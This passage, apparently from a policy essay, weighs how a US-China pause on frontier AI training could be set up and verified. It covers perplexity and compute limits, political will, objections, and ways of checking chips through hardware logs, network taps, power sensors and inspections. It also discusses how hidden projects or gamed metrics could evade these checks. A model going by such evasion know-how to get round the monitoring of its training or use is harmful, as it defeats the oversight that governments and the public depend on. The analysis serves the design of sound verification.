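Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4.

Perplexity has several advantages: it is a single number, it needs no list of dangerous tasks, and developers can often forecast it before a large training run. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, on 4 December, Jared Kaplan published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer might make a model worse at predicting the test texts without making it worse at anything else. Kaplan's objections carry some weight because he helped to discover in 2020 how predictably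 text prediction improves with compute.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would undermine a measure against misalignment, since reinforcement learning is one of its main sources. Human performance is also a poor guide to where to set the limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than quite small language models at predicting the next word.

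Governments could also limit how companies use their compute. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use about half of their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. Without a limit on total compute, the effect would not last long. If a company's compute doubles every seven months, it would have as much for research 16 months after the cut as it had before.

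The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies automate their research only with AI models at least nine months old. A similar rule backfired in Gan's model while a follower kept racing, so this rule makes more sense as part of an agreement with China than before one.

A limit on compute is the best basis for an agreement between rivals because it is the only one of these limits they can check before a dangerous model exists. Tests are still useful for deciding when to tighten the compute limit. MIRI's draft partly combines the two, since the treaty's technical staff could halt an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

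### Where the political will could come from

Neither group claims that governments are ready to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, and adding the harder limits later. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them.

Plan A expects the political will to come from a crisis. In its scenario, AI disrupts more and more jobs, and several shocks like the release of Mythos convince Washington that it is losing control. AI becomes the leading issue in the 2028 election, and the new president takes office with a mandate to act. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plan ready then shapes what follows.

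The events of 2026 partly tested this idea. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI research, and the US and China began their dialogue. But the break-ins did little visible damage, and they were evidently not enough to make either government accept a limit on development.

A larger crisis might also produce a different policy. A reader of the announcement *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) objected that most politicians don't connect AI with China, and that a president facing angry voters might take over the AI companies. A crisis could also speed up the AI race, as Sputnik sped up the space race, if people saw it as proof that the other side was ahead.

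### Other objections to a halt

American critics object that the leading country would give up its lead. MIRI acknowledges this drawback of its treaty but argues that racing is worse. Plan A is easier on the United States, which would get 35% of the world's compute, compared with 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. Chinese leaders might see this as permanent second place. In Plan A's scenario, they accept because they would otherwise fall further behind, but they would have less reason to accept if Chinese models caught up first.

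Since August the AI Futures Project has suggested that the United States might begin by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it. The regulation would also slow Chinese developers for a while, because they learn from American models.

A halt also delays benefits, including medicines that could save lives. MIRI replies that people could keep using today's AI and still develop specialised systems. This reply is weaker for diseases that only much more capable AI could help cure. Alexander argues that Plan A would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards and might bring a cure for cancer by 2035. He also thinks a very long delay would be a mistake, because AI could help prevent nuclear war and pandemics.

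In Plan A's scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. The plan relies on that growth to pay every American adult a dividend, starting at $45,000 a year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that such growth is realistic. If he is right, Plan A would have less to offer voters who lost their jobs.

The dividend is also relevant to the objection that the deal would concentrate power in the states that enforce it. People outside the United States would get an average of only $1,200 in the same year, which Plan A calls a concession to political reality. MIRI's treaty would let two governments decide what everyone else may build, and its monitoring of researchers would help a government that wanted to silence them. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people could control superintelligence. Plan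 A spreads power more widely among companies and countries, and each government would regulate only its own developers.

A failed pause could leave the world worse off than no pause. Davidson (2026), in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. By the time the deal broke down, there would be more chips, more companies able to use them, and a published collection of banned algorithms that a cheat could start using almost at once. Destroying the new data centres would remove the chips but leave the algorithms and the people who knew how to use them.

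MIRI's halt would leave fewer new algorithms to exploit, but chips could still accumulate in its monitored data centres, and in Gan's model growing compute alone was enough to undermine a pause. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding, but decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. A cap on new chips would be a milder way to slow a later race. It fits MIRI's treaty well but Plan A badly, because Plan A depends on rapidly growing compute both for its alignment research and for the wealth that is supposed to maintain public support.

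## How rival states could check that a pause is kept

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both let data centres keep running existing AI models while most training stopped, so each country would need to verify that the other was using its chips only for permitted work. Inspectors would have to count a country's AI chips, locate them, check what they are running, and look for work on undeclared chips. Failure at one of these tasks can defeat the others. For example, perfect monitoring of every declared data centre doesn't help if the forbidden training happens in an undeclared one.

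### Counting and locating the chips

Inspectors would start with AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are easier to detect and restrict than data or algorithms, and that their computing power can be measured.

Each country would first declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and visit a sample of the data centres. A rival could also check part of the list without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests looking at satellite images, electricity use, customs data and large payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of building sites, including one in Memphis, did not always match what companies had announced.

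Images give only a rough count of chips, as with Huawei's Horinger site, and smuggling makes national totals even less certain. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The Chinese government may not know the true figure either, so it could sign a false declaration in good faith. An amnesty for companies that admitted to holding smuggled chips would make the first count more accurate.

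### Learning what the chips are doing

A person standing beside a server can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could provide better evidence.

| Approach | What it could show | What it exposes to the inspecting state | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
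| Security features inside AI chips | A log of what each chip ran | Potentially the most, including models and data, unless the analysis is confidential | Simple versions are common, but secure ones may need new chips |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the work the operator declared | Code, models and customers' data, unless these stay in the building | Pilots, with unsolved technical problems |
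| Sensors for power use and other physical signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Little from the sensors themselves, more if inspectors re-run the declared work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Whatever staff report, so the programme needs a narrow scope | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the operator's account | Secrets that slip out under questioning | Could start soon |
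| Intelligence gathering | Anything that spies, hackers or intercepted messages can reach | Whatever the agency can get, with no agreed limit | Already in use |

Features inside chips could give the most complete record, but both countries would have to trust the chips' makers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on a meeting of over 100 specialists in May, adds that current versions offer little protection against physical tampering and mostly can't handle the largest models. China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, an allegation Nvidia denied.

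Network taps can work with existing chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, explains how they could do this without giving away the data they copy:

1. The tap copies the traffic and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hash. The operator stores the data inside the building.
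3. Later, inspectors pick some moments at random, and the operator feeds the stored data for those moments into a sealed computer on the site.
4. The computer checks the data against the hash, re-runs the work, and gives an answer in a form both sides have agreed, such as whether the chips were running a permitted model.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the records, because the operator can't predict which moments they will choose. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

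The engineering company Amodo describes its pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Amodo has also tried wiping a rack's memory to remove anything the operator had not declared. The first test took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, so this method is not yet practical for a busy data centre.

Sensors reveal less about a company's secrets, and one did well in a November trial. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing into an AI chip and trained a monitor on recordings of permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have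 to look for patterns across many chips. The monitor can also miss hidden training without any warning if the original recordings are corrupt, so inspectors would need to supervise those recordings closely.

A cryptographic proof could let an operator prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) reports on a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such proofs have historically taken far more computing than producing the answer itself, but the workshop report says the gap has narrowed quickly. A proof about one answer also can't rule out that other chips are training something else.

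The approaches that rely on people need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the risk of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining approaches so that one catches what another misses. Three checks that each had a 40% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 78% of the time if they failed independently. But some would tend to fail together, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also tell staff what to say in interviews. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring could concentrate power or slow innovation, and suggest requiring several parties to approve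 any enforcement action.

### How often inspectors would have to look

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips and each does an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an H100 manages in real training. The cluster would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty in about a month:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An inspector who came every two months could miss the whole run. Inspectors who came without warning at random times, once every 29 days on average, would have a 63% chance of arriving during the run. To raise that to 95%, they would have to come about every ten days. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detection deterred cheating. Random visits every 75 days on average would give that chance, but this counts visits on the last day of the run, when it may be too late to react.

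Visits are useless as the main check on larger clusters. The table is based on the assumption that doubling the chips halves the length of a training run, and on Scher and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year.

| Chips | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
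| 1,000 | 29 days | 3.2 days | 8.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.7 hours | 51 minutes |
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 46 minutes | 5 minutes |

Nobody can inspect a site every few hours, so large clusters need devices that record all the time. Inspectors could then visit less often, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the devices.

Better algorithms would also make smaller clusters a concern. After four years, training that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that in 22 days. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits and monitor many more buildings, unless a ban on algorithm research worked.

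This is harder than the task Baker and colleagues considered, which was overseeing thousands of chips running for several months. Three thousand chips running for three months would do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times MIRI's limit. Their methods are therefore better suited to policing the largest training runs than to enforcing a near-total halt.

### What is possible today, and at what price

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could already verify some AI agreements, such as one to pool resources in a joint project. They could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues think this would become possible within about five years of serious effort, even if algorithms improve fast and training is spread over many small sites.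 One way would be to install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse the evidence in private.

Even after five years, governments would struggle to check detailed rules for AI in weapons, because armies would have to reveal too much about how the weapons work. Neither country could probably verify the promise to keep people involved in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

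The blogger David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause signed before verification tools are ready would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Checking that a building is drawing almost no power is much easier than checking what its chips are computing. But a shutdown would deprive people of the AI services that MIRI's treaty and Plan A both promise to keep running. Better tools would make a pause less disruptive and harder to break.

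Plan A would begin with tools that check only that chips are running permitted models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on these tools alone. They would be enough to verify a complete stop to training, but Plan A lets training resume in 2030, and inspectors would then have to check the training itself, which is harder. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between running a model and training one, because much of it consists of running a model and scoring its answers.

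Plan A also suggests stopping training by limiting how fast racks of chips can send data to each other. Training a large model normally requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers requires much less. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model. The limit reveals nothing about the model, so a rival has little reason to object to it. But researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, and nobody knows how well these methods would work for the largest models.

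The monitoring equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. Plan A's estimate is single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. That would be $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Cankaya's target for equipping existing sites is below 10% of the cost of the hardware, and ideally below 1%. These figures are estimates and goals, and they leave out the commercial cost of any work that the monitoring slows down or forbids. The pilots so far cover racks of chips, not whole data centres.

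### Hidden projects

About 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The remaining 1% could still be a lot of compute. Plan A's scenario assumes a hidden project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. At the speed in the earlier example, that project could do 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half.

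*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) nevertheless argues that a hidden project could not keep pace with the open ones. It estimates that having a tenth of the compute would slow recursive self-improvement about sixfold (80% range 3.5 to 8). In its scenario, companies use about half the world's chips for AI research, so the hidden project has 1/200 as much compute as those companies combined. If each further tenfold cut in compute slowed progress by the same factor, the project would be about 60 times slower. Five years of secret work would then achieve what those companies could do in a month of unrestricted research. If inspectors had missed ten times as many chips, it would achieve nearly six months' worth.

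These figures are more reassuring for Plan A than for MIRI's halt. Under Plan A, the open projects keep improving after 2030 and the hidden one falls further behind. During a long halt, a hidden project making even very slow progress would eventually get ahead of everyone else, though it would have no newly published algorithms to use.

Larsen says many of Plan A's authors had different intuitions about hidden projects and are still substantially uncertain. The estimate of how much progress slows with less compute depends on how fast algorithms are improving, which outsiders don't know. The scenario also assumes that the countries soon become confident they can prevent theft of model weights. A hidden project that stole a leading model would start at the frontier, so having fewer chips would matter much less. Larsen also wants better ways to limit how much a project could gain from distillation.

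A large hidden project would be easier to find than a small one. An H100 chip and its supporting equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, so half a million would need about 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, but the site would still need a major power supply and cooling system. A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large hospital. Finding one that small would depend more on sales records and informants than on satellites.

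### When openness is itself a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such agreements are hard to reach because monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance without threatening the inspected state's security. If the inspecting state needs to see more than the inspected state can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both would keep it.

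They find this problem in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq's fears had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

AI creates the same problem in at least two ways. Inspectors who learn what a data centre is running might also learn how to build a better model, or steal one. A country preparing to sabotage its rival, as MAIM advises, could also use an honest list of the rival's data centres to choose targets. Hashes and sealed computers reduce the risk of theft, but they can't hide a location that a country has declared. Rivals might therefore have to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, as Mazarr proposes, when they declare their data centres.

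Monitoring that gives states more assurance without revealing more of their secrets can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues give an example from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible.

### Missiles and biological weapons

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, made short-notice visits to declared sites, and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country.

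The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors could measure what left the gates and X-ray part of it, but they couldn't walk around the factory. This let them tell the two missiles apart while learning little about how the Soviet Union built either. Washington had at first demanded inspections almost anywhere, but backed away from that demand when Moscow became willing to accept it, partly because American officials didn't want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants. The two countries overcame this conflict between verification and secrecy, which Coe and Vaynman describe, by limiting what inspectors could see.

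The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. American intelligence later detected Russia testing a banned cruise missile without the help of inspectors. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. In Gan's main example, a pause fails once the response window is shorter than about seven months, so governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and what to do if it is real.

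The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and production of biological weapons but has never had inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. A secret AI project might have far fewer staff, so governments shouldn't assume that someone will report it quickly.

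Countries spent much of the 1990s discussing inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001. American officials said the inspections could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets, and still wouldn't reliably catch cheats. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument closely. The history also has another explanation. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it considered them of little military use, so it could accept a weak agreement in 1972 because it thought it had little to lose if others cheated. Neither the United States nor China thinks it has little to lose if others cheat on an AI agreement.

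Large data centres, like missiles, are easier to find than biological laboratories. But the INF Treaty banned an entire class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. AI chips would remain legal under a pause, and the same chip can serve customers or train a forbidden model, much as a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. Shutting data centres down would make verification more like that of the INF Treaty, but at a high economic cost.

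### What governments could build before an agreement

Governments could start by paying for better monitoring tools and for people to look for ways around them. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team looks for weaknesses in monitoring systems and publishes the results, including failures. Rivals will trust a system more if their own experts have tried to defeat it. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, so companies may be willing to host larger trials.

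Governments could also require new data centres to have space and connections for monitoring devices, since adding them later costs more. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that being able to prove what a data centre is doing should count as part of its security. Some chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine. Customers have commercial reasons to want proof of which model they are using, so this work would be useful even without a treaty.

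A register of large chip purchases and legal protection for whistleblowers would need no new technology. Governments could also ask companies to report how they divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular public reports, checked by an outside auditor, that separate compute used for research on stronger models from compute used for serving customers and other work. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If a 6% error let a company with a million chips hide its use of 60,000, those chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours. Such reports could support a slowdown in which companies shift compute away from research, but not a near-total halt.

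The United States began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the first treaty to limit nuclear tests. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. This helped the two governments settle a long argument about measurement, and a treaty they had signed in 1974 took effect in 1990.

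The United States and China could try something similar with AI before agreeing to any limits. Each could provide a small cluster of older chips running a model whose weights are already public, and let the other's engineers install monitoring devices and try to identify what the chips are doing. Neither side would have to reveal a new model or the location of an important site. Both would learn how often the devices raise false alarms, and whether engineers from the two countries can agree on what caused them.
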